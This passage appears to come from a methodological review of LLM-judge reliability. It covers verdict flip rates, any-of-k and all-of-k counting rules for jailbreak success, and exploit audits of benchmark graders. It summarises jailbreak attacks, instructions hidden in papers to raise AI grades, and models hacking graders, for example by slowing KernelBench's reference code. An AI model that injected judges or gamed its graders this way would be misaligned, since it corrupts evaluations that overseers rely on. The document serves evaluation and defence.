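In the table below, the waver fractions for the three Claude judges come from dividing the flip rate by the conditional intensity. The last column gives the share of MT-Bench comparisons in which the leading model changed between runs, counting only the first turn of each conversation.

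| Judge | Arena-Hard flip rate | Arena-Hard waver fraction | Arena-Hard conditional intensity | AlpacaEval 2 flip rate | MT-Bench lead changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 12.5% | 39.6% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.4% | 34.0% | 0.24% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 14% | 37.8% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 9% | 39.8% | not completed | 14.7% |

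The flip rates on the two comparison benchmarks ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's principal judge, gave the same verdict all ten times on about seven in eight Arena-Hard items. On the rest, a pair of runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

The conditional intensity is close to 40% for every judge, which reflects the items more than the judges. The judges differ mainly in how many items they waver on. If every split from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common among the wavering items, the average intensity would be 40.7%. If each wavering item had a single dissenting run, it would be 20%. Only 26% of Gemini's wavering Arena-Hard items had a single dissent, so they range from slightly doubtful to evenly balanced. Both the number of wavering items and the conditional intensity depend on the number of runs. More runs expose more wavering items, and the average for equally common splits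 falls from 50% with five runs to 37% with twenty, so studies should be compared at the same R.

Some of the gap between judges may come from the test settings rather than the models. Ayyagari left caching on, and if Haiku's endpoint reused earlier replies more often than the others, Haiku would look steadier than it is. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform accepts, and nobody knows whether a larger one would raise or lower its flip rate.

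### Why rankings stay steadier than verdicts

The flips mostly cancelled out in the totals. Gemini's top model, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs, though two closely matched Llama models swapped places in four of them. Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs.

Ayyagari then tested how many of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ten-model ranking a single run could separate. The test resampled the prompts, drew one run for each, and counted a pair as unresolved if its order held in fewer than 95% of resamples. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs were unresolved. Six were still unresolved when Ayyagari averaged each item's ten runs to remove the judge's noise. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, judge noise added at most one unresolved pair to those already left unresolved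 by the choice of prompts.

The variance formula from the previous section gives the same answer. When a verdict has two outcomes, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the mean flip rate equals the average of p(1 − p), which is the part of the variance that comes from trials. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, this part is about 0.025, while the total variance is 0.25 for a model that wins half its comparisons. Unlimited re-runs would therefore shrink the standard error by only about 5%.

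In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector tasks, GPT-4o mini graded 200 instances per task ten times. The resulting intervals for the mean scores were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

Ayyagari recommends re-running the judge at least five times for any published leaderboard entry. Ayyagari also recommends publishing the results of every run, reporting the waver fraction and conditional intensity separately, disabling caching, and using judges from at least two model families. The choice of judge mattered more than the re-runs did. Ayyagari listed 15 head-to-head results to expect from vendors' product tiers, public leaderboards and similar evidence. Twelve held in all ten Gemini runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge.

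Five re-runs of thousands of items are plenty to distinguish a judge like Haiku from one like Sonnet, but they are too few to show much about a single close item. If a judge gives one verdict 60% of the time, the majority of five runs will give the other verdict about 32% of the time.

### A pinned judge that changed a fifth of its outcomes

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found far more flips than Ayyagari, who tested no OpenAI judges. Yorke ran a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. The judge compared two fixed answers to each of 500 Arena-Hard prompts, once in each order, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win, loss or tie. Three identical runs on one day gave overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between any two runs.

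The overall score barely moved because the changes went both ways. Of the 105 prompts whose grades changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Even so, a one-point change was enough to alter the model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. When Yorke scored the three runs against Arena-Hard's published results, the same model, with the same answers, ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

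Several features of the design could explain why this rate is about four times Gemini's. Yorke chose two models of nearly equal strength, so close comparisons are common, and each outcome combines two judge calls. A tie in one order and a slight preference in the other also counts as a win, though counting these cases as ties lowers the rate only to 19.3%.

The output format may have the largest effect on how often outcomes change on a re-run. In four set-ups that asked for the verdict alone, without reasoning first, only 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed, possibly because tiny numerical differences grow as the judge writes out its reasoning. But the verdict-only instructions also dropped other steps, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

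The verdict-only judge's outcomes also differed from the default set-up's in 41.6% of cases, and ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. An auditor who switches to it for more consistent repeats is therefore measuring a different judge from the one submitters will face.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a small check in which three newer LLM judges each graded 15 cases from a Thai bar exam three times at temperature zero. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877.

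Hosted judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all changed verdicts at temperature zero, though some Claude models hardly did. But Yorke cites earlier work by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty that found no variation at temperature zero in open-weight judges run locally, as we would expect from Thinking Machines Lab's explanation.

### Fifty trials per question

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used far fewer questions and many more trials. Two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two good answers to each of 29 questions. They did so 50 times at temperature 1, the default setting, and ten times at temperature zero. The study defines an item's flip rate as

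flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict) / (number of trials)

Yagubyan's flip rate is the chance that one trial differs from the majority, whereas Ayyagari's is the chance that two trials disagree. If an item's trials split 80–20, its flip rate is 20% by Yagubyan's definition and about 32% by Ayyagari's.

At temperature 1, the average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan's interpretation, that one verdict in seven changes on a re-run, is too low. The published figures for GPT-4o-mini imply that two runs would disagree about 18% of the time if each question's verdicts fell into only two of the three possible outcomes.

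At temperature zero, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions, splitting evenly on one of them. Yagubyan attributes this to how the service runs the model. But the study also randomised the order of the two answers between trials, and a perfectly repeatable judge that always picked the first answer would split evenly too. The paper's labels don't resolve this, because "A" means the first answer shown in one place and GPT-4o-mini's answer in another. The results from Ayyagari and Yorke are stronger evidence on temperature zero, because every run in those studies used the same order or pair of orders.

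Sampling causes much of the variation at ordinary temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that earlier studies found identical verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Yorke's default judge, at 79%, is well below the temperature-zero figure. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with sampling on. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of conversations.

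Switching sampling off didn't make that judge more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier had it check summaries for factual errors and compared its labels with human labels. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) was 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% for a single sampled run and 80.6% for the majority vote of three.

Some judges can't be set to temperature zero. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) set all their judges to zero except GPT-5.6 Luna, which runs only at temperature 1.

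### Borderline items and the trials they need

Flips are most common on borderline items because the chance that two runs disagree, 2p(1 − p), is largest when p is one half. Two runs disagree half the time at p = 0.5 but only 2% of the time at p = 0.99. Yorke could check this directly by using one run to measure how strongly the judge favoured an answer and comparing other runs to count flips.

| Strength of preference (0 = tie, 2 = strongest) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
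|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that changed on a re-run | 43.4% | 33.8% | 17.6% | 4.3% | 5.5% |

Yagubyan's questions divide similarly. Fourteen had an average flip rate of 2.9%, and the other fifteen averaged 23.6%. Hardly any had a rate close to the 13.6% average across both judges.

An item can also be borderline for one judge and clear for another. On one writing question, GPT-4o-mini split 56–44, while GPT-4.1-mini picked the opposite answer in all 50 trials. On an ethics question, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, while GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 38%. An auditor therefore can't rely on a cheap judge to find the items that will be unstable for the judge under test.

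The number of trials needed rises steeply as the verdicts on an item near an even split. The next table gives the number of trials needed for the majority to match the judge's more common verdict 95% of the time, assuming two outcomes and independent trials.

| Chance that one trial gives the less common verdict | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials needed | 1 | 3 | 7 | about 15 | about 65 | about 420 |

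If all of Yagubyan's questions had the average flip rate of 13.6%, a majority of three trials would be right about 95% of the time, but in the actual data, reaching that accuracy overall took eleven trials. Stable questions needed only three, while even 50 were not enough for the unstable ones.

A majority vote shows which answer a judge picks most often, but it can mislead an exploit audit if the real grader calls the judge only once. An exploit that passes each call with probability p = 0.4 will lose almost every large majority vote, yet it will pass on 40% of submissions, so the audit needs to estimate p itself.

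### From a published flip rate to the error of one verdict

Take Gemini's Arena-Hard flip rate of 4.94%. A reader who applied it to every item would solve

2m(1 − m) = 0.0494

for m, the chance that a single run gives the less common verdict. The answer is m = 2.5%, which sounds negligible.

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of items. A single run's error on those items is probably close to zero, though ten identical verdicts can't rule out a small one. On the other 12.5% (the waver fraction), two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time (the conditional intensity). Solving 2m(1 − m) = 0.396 gives a single-run error, m, of 27% on these items.

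A single verdict on a wavering item therefore has a 27% chance of differing from the judge's usual verdict, roughly ten times the figure from the average. Wavering items make up 12.5% of the benchmark, so about 3.4% of all verdicts differ in this way, or 170 of the 5,000 comparisons in one run. Someone who reads only the total can ignore them, but someone who uses single verdicts to list the exploitable tasks will misclassify some, mostly those where the exploit works about half the time.

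"Error" here means a departure from how the judge usually grades the answer. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, similarly defines dependability as how reproducible a score is, whether or not the score is correct.

### Whether the results carry over to exploits

An exploit can make a judge's verdicts more or less variable. Suppose a judge passes a certain kind of poor submission 1% of the time, so two runs on the same submission disagree about 2% of the time. An exploit that raises the pass rate to 50% makes two runs disagree half the time. A stronger exploit that raises it to 99% brings disagreement back to about 2%, though the judge now passes nearly every such submission. If an auditor relied on the original 2% to justify one trial per item, that trial would give a good estimate of each item's pass rate under the stronger exploit, but under the weaker one it would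 be equally likely to come out as a pass or a fail.

Yagubyan and Yorke also both chose closely matched answers, which makes flips common. An audit's control arm consists of poor submissions that a judge should reject easily, so it may show fewer flips than either study found. The frequency of flips also depends on the pass mark. If a judge's scores for a submission vary between 6 and 7 out of 10, its verdict never changes with a pass mark of 5 but often changes with a pass mark of 7.

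Repeats of a single prompt also miss the effect of its wording, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends varying the instructions to measure it. Yorke tried this with grading criteria that put accuracy first. The overall score fell by only half a point, but 26.9% of outcomes changed, 6.7 percentage points more than re-runs alone would produce. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tested 25 judges on reworded requests, likewise recommends comparing reworded prompts with unchanged repeats, using the same interface that the judge will use in practice.

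The most direct remedy is to grade the exploits themselves repeatedly. Grading 50 stored submissions of an exploit five times each takes 250 judge calls and gives a flip rate for that exploit with that judge and those instructions. Submissions whose grades vary need more trials.

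## Experiments that repeat an attack and change the counting rule

Repeating an attack raises its any-of-k rate and lowers its all-of-k rate, and researchers have published large movements in both directions.

When the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) repeated a set of attacks that try to hijack AI agents, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each trial, two attempts would bring the average to 82%. So if the institute made more than two attempts, the chance of success must have varied a lot between attacks, and some attacks hardly ever worked.

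*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likens comparing an any-of-392 rate with a single-attempt rate to comparing two-year survival in one group of patients with three-year survival in another. The counting rule can also change which attack or defence looks better. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues on GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly changes the text of a request did worse than a trained attack on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

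*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences by making 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. One defence stopped 99.8% of attempts and another stopped 95.6%, so at most about 20 attempts got past the first and up to 440 got past the second. The successes against the first defence were spread over 12 requests, while those against the second were concentrated on 10. The first defence was therefore far better by the average success rate per attempt, but no better by the share of requests on which at least one of the 100 attempts succeeded.

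Zhang and colleagues also found that one set of their own trials was nearly worthless because the hundred attempts differed only through batching effects. The attack produced the same prompt every time, and the target ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They raised the temperature to 1 and re-ran the whole experiment. They now recommend dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. In their main results after the re-run, this ratio was 0.97 to 1.00. A low ratio isn't always a fault, because a defence that blocks an attempt may return the same stock refusal each time.

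### Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one

Monteuuis and colleagues instead made the rule stricter. They were concerned that a jailbreak prompt published as a success may work only half the time when someone tries it again. They therefore counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict all k times, with k set to 1, 5 and 10.

The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The researchers used four published attacks: Best-of-N, which submits random variations of a request until one works; PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt; and Crescendo, which spreads the request over several conversation turns. The targets were five open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters: three Llama models from Meta, one Gemma model from Google and one Granite model from IBM. The researchers ran each attack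 with five random seeds and measured the results with two versions of Llama Guard, which have 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. PAIR's success rate fell from 96% to 80%. The largest fall was for Best-of-N against the 70-billion-parameter Llama, with the larger judge. PAIR still had the highest success rate, followed by TAP and then Best-of-N. The size of the fall is informative but its direction is not, because a rate that requires ten harmful verdicts can't exceed one that requires only the first of them.

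If each of PAIR's answers had the same 96% chance of being labelled harmful, only 66% of them would have received that label ten times in a row. The measured 80% therefore suggests that Llama Guard labelled most answers consistently and a minority inconsistently. For example, if it always flagged three-quarters of the answers and flagged the rest 84% of the time, 96% would be flagged on a single verdict and 79% on all ten. Ayyagari and Yagubyan found the same kind of split in judges grading ordinary answers.

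With the judge's temperature at zero, the rate was the same for one verdict and ten in every combination, so the judge's sampling caused the whole fall. Monteuuis and colleagues describe the repeats in some places as new verdicts on one answer, and in others as new uses of the prompt, which would produce a new answer each time. At the target's standard temperature of 0.5, new answers would have varied and some would probably have been safe, which would have lowered the rate even with a perfectly consistent judge. The flat curves therefore suggest that the judge labelled the same stored answer repeatedly. If so, the experiment measures how consistently Llama Guard labels an answer, and is weak evidence of how reliably a jailbreak prompt works, which was the original concern.

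The largest effect in the study comes from the judge's temperature, but the paper gives two different accounts of it. According to the introduction, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict rate by up to 54 points. According to the results section, it lowers the ten-verdict rate by 54 points, from 86% to 32% for Crescendo. The second account is more credible because it includes the actual rates and fits a simple calculation. If the judge at temperature 1 flagged each of those 86% of answers nine times in ten and never flagged the others, the single-verdict rate would drop only to 77%, but the ten-verdict rate would drop to 30%. A fairly small amount of randomness in each verdict can therefore change the rate greatly under the all-of-10 rule.

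The number of prompts is also uncertain. The researchers mention a 10-prompt evaluation set when discussing the spread between seeds, but their appendix on confidence intervals gives 1,000 prompts and five seeds, or 5,000 runs for each rate. Almost every rate and difference in the results is an even number, which fits 10 prompts and five seeds, because each of the 50 runs would count for two percentage points. For a rate of 96%, the Wilson interval is 87% to 99% with 50 runs and 95.4% to 96.5% with 5,000. The uncertainty for new requests is wider still, because five runs on one prompt are not equivalent to one run on each of five prompts.

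The flat curves came from judges that the researchers ran on their own GPUs, but hosted judges can change their verdicts even at temperature zero. When the researchers tested hosted Claude models, the variation between repeated answers depended on both the prompt and the model. They used harmless prompts in that test because the provider's terms of service ruled out jailbreaks.

### Whether a single verdict is biased upwards

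If p is the chance that the judge flags a given answer, the mean exploit rate is the average of p, and one verdict per answer estimates it without bias. Requiring all ten verdicts to flag the answer estimates the average of p¹⁰, which is smaller. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that any success rate based on one verdict is "upward-biased" and recommend more than five verdicts for an unbiased figure. This is wrong for the mean exploit rate, because the single-verdict rate is too high only as an estimate of the all-of-10 rate.

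The researchers' appendix shows that as k increases, the all-of-k rate keeps falling towards the share of answers for which p is exactly 1. That share is zero for a judge that samples from all possible tokens. No value of k therefore gives the correct rate, and using five or ten verdicts is a convention that papers need to state.

A single verdict could overstate the share of answers that are truly harmful if the judge's false alarms outnumber its misses, but only a comparison with human labels can show whether they do. The all-of-10 rule removes false alarms but adds misses. A judge that flags a truly harmful answer 95% of the time will flag it in all ten trials only 60% of the time. A majority vote reduces both false alarms and misses that occur by chance.

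The success rate taken directly from an attack's search is biased upward. In this study, Best-of-N could try up to 10,000 variations per request, and its search usually stops at the first harmful verdict. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, a search of up to 10,000 variations will almost certainly end in a false alarm even when no variation works. A paper that counts the verdict that ended the search is therefore reporting an any-of-10,000 rate that includes false alarms. Judging the selected prompt again removes most of this bias. Monteuuis and colleagues also tried a stricter search that accepted a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts. Prompts selected this way later scored 12 to 30 points higher on the all-of-10 rate than prompts accepted after one.

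### Predicting many trials from a few

An auditor may want the any-of-1,000 rate without running 1,000 trials on every item. SABER, a method from Feng and colleagues, uses the fact that this rate depends only on how p is distributed across items. It assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many items have a p close to zero.

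The auditor runs n trials on each item and counts the successes, then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. Averaging the chance of at least one success in N trials over the Beta distribution gives

expected any-of-N rate = 1 − [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When α = 1 the formula reduces to N/(N + β). With β = 9, the mean exploit rate is 10%, the any-of-10 rate is 10/19, or 53%, and the any-of-100 rate is 100/109, or 92%.

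The same mean can go with very different results under repetition. In every row of the next table the mean exploit rate is 10%.

| How p is distributed | Any of 10 | Any of 100 | Any of 1,000 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every item | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 9 | 53% | 92% | 99% | 0.001% |
| Beta, α = 0.1, β = 0.9 | 26% | 41% | 53% | 1.3% |
| 1 on a tenth of items, 0 on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

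For large N, the share of items that never succeed shrinks in proportion to N to the power −α. Feng and colleagues therefore get their best predictions by starting from the measured any-of-n rate and using only α from the fit:

predicted any-of-N rate = 1 − (1 − any-of-n rate) × (n/N)^α

For one attack on GPT-4.1 mini, the fitted α was 0.37. If 75% of requests had succeeded within 100 attempts, the formula would predict 89% within 1,000, because the share still failing would shrink by a factor of 10^0.37, or about 2.3. At one point the paper links a small α to fast growth in risk, but this contradicts the formula, in which a larger α makes the share still failing shrink faster.

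To test the method, the researchers made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, for 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request and predicted the any-of-1,000 rate from them. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the shortcut that uses each request's observed success rate as its p. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 published errors average 1.66. The largest error was 6 points, and nine of the 12 predictions were too low. With 80 requests and ten attempts on each, the average error was still only about 3 points.

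This was a fairly easy test because the prediction extrapolated only tenfold beyond the data, and the measured any-of-1,000 rates ranged from 72% to 100%, so the attack succeeded at least once on most requests in every combination. A Beta distribution gives no items a success rate of exactly zero, so its any-of-N rate always climbs towards 100% as N grows. Real sets of items may contain some on which the exploit can't work. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 85 of 100 requests produced no success in 100 attempts.

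Suppose an exploit's success probability per trial, p, is 0.5 on half the items and 0 on the other half. The any-of-100 and any-of-1,000 rates are then both 50%. But fitting a Beta distribution to 100 trials per item gives an α of about 0.15, and the formula then predicts that the rate will rise to about 65% at 1,000 trials. In the researchers' checks, the Beta distribution fitted acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations, and they link the poor fits to an excess of items with p near 0 or 1. Their extension adds a share of impossible items, but 100 straight failures only put p below about 3%, so the data can't distinguish an impossible item from one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries.

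*Escaping Alignment* (2026) raises a related problem with long extrapolations. Using budgets of around 10,000 attempts on open-weight models, it finds that success rates don't follow a fixed power of the number of attempts, N, and that the hardest few prompts in a finite set determine the end of the curve. A published benchmark also has a finite set of items, so the fitted curve becomes less useful to an auditor as fewer items remain unbroken.

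An auditor can guard against the worst errors by plotting each item's success count before fitting a model. If most items show either no successes or nearly all successes, the any-of-N rate has probably already stopped rising, and the Beta formula will overestimate it.

### A mostly null result, with ten gradings per paper

In these jailbreak experiments, the judge only labelled the result. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) attacked the judge itself by hiding instructions in papers that models graded out of ten on a five-part rubric. Half of the 144 papers were student essays and half were longer research papers. Each model graded each paper ten times at temperature 1 in each of seven conditions: a control with no hidden instruction, and a short or long instruction placed at the beginning, middle or end.

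That makes 1,440 gradings per model and condition. The reported total of roughly 40,000 matches the four frontier set-ups: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, adds about 10,000 more.

| Model | Effect of hidden instructions on the average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | near zero in almost all conditions |
| GPT-5.2, both settings | small, none of practical importance |
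| Gemini 3 Pro | over 10 percentage points for some placements in the longer papers |
| GPT-4o mini | nearly 20 percentage points on average |

Across the pooled frontier models, the instructions raised scores by about 2.6 percentage points, roughly a quarter of a point out of ten. The increase was statistically significant but too small to matter for most grading.

The repeats help make the null results informative. Suppose that gradings of the same paper have a standard deviation of one point out of ten, and that an instruction shifts every paper's score equally. With one grading per paper in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the average effect would be about 2.3 percentage points, almost as large as the pooled effect. With ten gradings, it would be about 0.7 percentage points. A near-zero result from this design is therefore good evidence that those instructions had little average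 effect on those papers. For any single paper, ten gradings per condition would leave a margin of almost 9 percentage points.

An average can also hide rare successes. If an instruction raised a paper's score from 5/10 to 10/10 in 1% of gradings and did nothing otherwise, the average would rise by only half a percentage point. A student who could submit 20 times would have an 18% chance of at least one perfect score, compared with 1% for a single submission. A mean change near zero therefore doesn't bound the any-of-k rate from above tightly enough for an exploit audit.

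Grading the same attacks more times would not have widened the range of attacks, either. The study covers two instructions in three positions, and the researchers warn that more sophisticated attacks may do better. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) is about this difference between gaps in the evidence that more data can close and gaps that it can't.

Other studies of judges as targets suggest that the second kind of gap is large here. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers of research papers and found that wording mattered more than any other factor. The strongest wording almost determined the outcome with Gemini 3 Flash, while weaker versions did much less. Instructions at the bottom of the paper worked best on that model, but Wanjura and colleagues found that end placement had little or no effect on Gemini 3 Pro. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving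 Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested an injection on an essay grader whose instructions included no protection. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and every essay gained at least two points.

An auditor could learn more from a design like the Wharton one by counting the gradings above a pass mark as well as averaging the scores. If all 1,440 gradings in a condition were of papers that normally fail, and none passed, the 95% upper bound on the mean exploit rate for those papers would be about 0.2%. For new papers of the same kind, it would be about 2%, because that bound depends on the number of papers, not the number of gradings.

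## Audits and training runs: whether one success is a vulnerability

Suppose an auditor tries an exploit 20 times on one item and it works once. A security tester would usually report a vulnerability. A leaderboard operator might answer that an attack that fails so often hardly matters. Both can be right, because the tester is judging whether the exploit can work and the operator is judging how much harm it does.

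### The argument from one success

A grader is secure against an exploit only if the exploit can't earn a pass. A single verified pass caused by the exploit therefore shows that the grader isn't secure against it.

The 19 failures lower the estimate of p but don't weaken this conclusion. With one success in 20 trials, the exact 95% interval for p is 0.1% to 25%, and more failures would lower it, but never to zero.

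A record of nothing but failures is weaker evidence, because the model may have missed a flaw by chance or lacked the information to find it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from KernelBench, a benchmark on which models write fast code for graphics chips. The score compares the speed of the submitted code with that of a reference program, so a model can cheat by slowing the reference down. In 49 attempts on one task, a model that couldn't see the grading code never tried this. Models that could read the code did it twice. The 49 failures alone would have given an auditor no hint of the flaw.

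The argument then turns to the attacker's opportunities. If p is 0.05, one attempt will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Attackers can also choose when to submit and which exploit to use. In the earlier example of the busy servers, an auditor who spreads trials over many days would measure a 20% success rate, but an attacker who noticed the pattern would submit on busy days and get 40%. Zhong and colleagues tested eight published attack strategies on a set of terminal tasks after repairing the graders. The average success rate was 39%, but the best strategy worked 73% of the time, and a sensible attacker would use that one.

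By 2024, NCC Group, a security consultancy, was advising testers to repeat their payloads (the attack texts they send to a model). A tester who sends each text once will miss many that work only sometimes.

The 64% depends on what the attacker is allowed to retry. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, p is 0.05 on each, and the leaderboard accepts only complete runs. An attacker who submits 20 runs and keeps the best one will gain about 9 points on average, compared with 5 for a single run. To reach 64 points, the attacker would have to retry each item separately and keep every success. Practising on a private copy of the judge lets the attacker find better wording, which raises p, but a lucky verdict in practice doesn't carry over to the official run, where the judge samples a new verdict.

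### What one success leaves open

The operator objects that one success proves an exploit exists but doesn't measure how much it inflates scores. Suppose the official run calls the judge once per item, and the exploit's success probability p is 0.1 on all 100 items. A submitter who would otherwise score zero can expect to gain 10 points. The any-of-10 rate on the same benchmark is 65%, so reading it as the share of a score that could be unearned would overestimate that share by 55 points. Run-to-run variation is too small to account for the difference, since about 95% of single runs would gain between 4 and 16 points.

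The gain is even smaller for a model that can solve some of the items honestly. If it solves 60 of them, the exploit can help only on the other 40, and the expected gain is 4 points.

The objection is stronger against stochastic judges than against ordinary software, since a judge that samples its verdicts may occasionally pass almost anything. Calling both judges vulnerable wouldn't help a developer choose between one that an exploit fools once in a thousand trials and one that it fools nine times in ten. One success is a good reason to look for a repair, but the developer can't use it alone to decide which repair to make first or how far to distrust a published score.

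Much of the disagreement goes away once people say which question they are asking.

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Can this exploit ever fool this grader? | One verified success |
| How many points would one official run gain? | The mean exploit rate on items the submitter would otherwise fail |
| What could someone gain by retrying each item k times? | The any-of-k rate |
| What could someone gain from the best of k complete runs? | The mean exploit rate and the spread between runs |
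| Will the exploit work every time? | The all-of-k rate |
| Which items need repair first? | The number of successes on each item |

### BenchJack and the judge in WebArena

Wang and colleagues designed BenchJack to test whether a benchmark has an exploit at all. The system first maps how the benchmark grades its tasks, then looks for each of eight kinds of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. Across ten benchmarks, it reported 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark, and those affecting every task produced nearly all of the exploitable score.

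The ten working exploits used six of the eight kinds of flaw, and prompt injection against a judge was not one of the six. Wang and colleagues place it, along with weak string matching, "on the benign end of the spectrum". They explain that some flaws expose the grader directly, such as letting the submission run in the same environment as the tests. Milder flaws may not be exploitable at all, or may depend heavily on the type of task and the grading model.

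That explanation is partly a claim about p, since an injection that fools one judge may fail against another. But the audit does not measure p for any judge. Only one of the ten benchmarks, WebArena, lists an LLM judge as part of its grading. On some of its 812 web-browsing tasks, the grading code pastes the agent's answer into the judge's instructions without marking where it starts or ends. A single judge call then decides the task, so one successful injection does a lot of damage, as Wang and colleagues point out.

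BenchJack's exploit passed all 812 WebArena tasks, but this doesn't measure how easily the judge can be fooled. The exploit took the reference answers from files that the agent's browser could open. Where a task called for a judge, a stand-in program returned a pass. No real judge read an injected answer, and the paper reports no repeated judge trials. Its low severity rating for judge injection is therefore a reasonable opinion that the audit didn't test.

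BenchJack was instructed to find one simple exploit that works on as many tasks as possible, which may also have steered it away from judges. A flaw that passes every task every time beats an injection that works on a third of attempts, so the system had little reason to develop the injection. After a first round of repairs to WebArena, which included marking off the agent's answer in the judge's instructions, a new BenchJack exploit passed 52 of the 812 tasks. It relied entirely on weak string matching, so the result doesn't show that the repaired judge resists injection.

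Wang and colleagues also published a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. The five about judges cover recommended steps such as separating the submission from the instructions, removing text that looks like an instruction, and checking the judge's scores against simple rules. None of the 30 questions covers how often the judge passes the same injected answer across repeated gradings. Designers who follow the checklist could add that test with little effort by storing a few dozen injected answers and grading each several times.

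In the repair experiments, one round of repairs cut the success rates of almost all the original exploits to near zero. But when Wang and colleagues had BenchJack attack the repaired benchmarks afresh, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, the first exploit passed all 500 and its replacement passed 400. A rate of zero for an old exploit shows that the developer blocked that exploit, but finding out whether the grader is any safer requires a new search.

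### Attempts and tasks in the hacker-fixer study

Zhong and colleagues measured both how often attacks succeed and how many tasks they can break. Their method for repairing graders uses three models in turn. A hacker tries to pass a task without doing it. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the grader to block the trick. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the grading code for most of the process, and fixers working on different tasks can share repairs.

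The paper begins with an audit that found 323 hackable tasks among 1,968, or 16%. The audit's counts of passing attempts and successful hacks match those in the hardening study described at the start, which put the hackable share at 22%, so the two papers appear to describe the same attacks. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates between overlapping collections, which may account for some of the difference. An any-of-k rate can evidently change by several percentage points without new trials when researchers count the items differently.

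In the main test, a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, played all three roles on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then attacked the original and repaired graders without hints or access to the grading code. It made three attempts to cheat on each task and three honest attempts for comparison.

| | Original graders | Repaired graders |
|---|---|---|
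| Attacks that passed | 39.2% | 16.7% |
| Tasks with at least one pass in three attacks | 55.8% | 30.3% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 76.1% | 65.2% |
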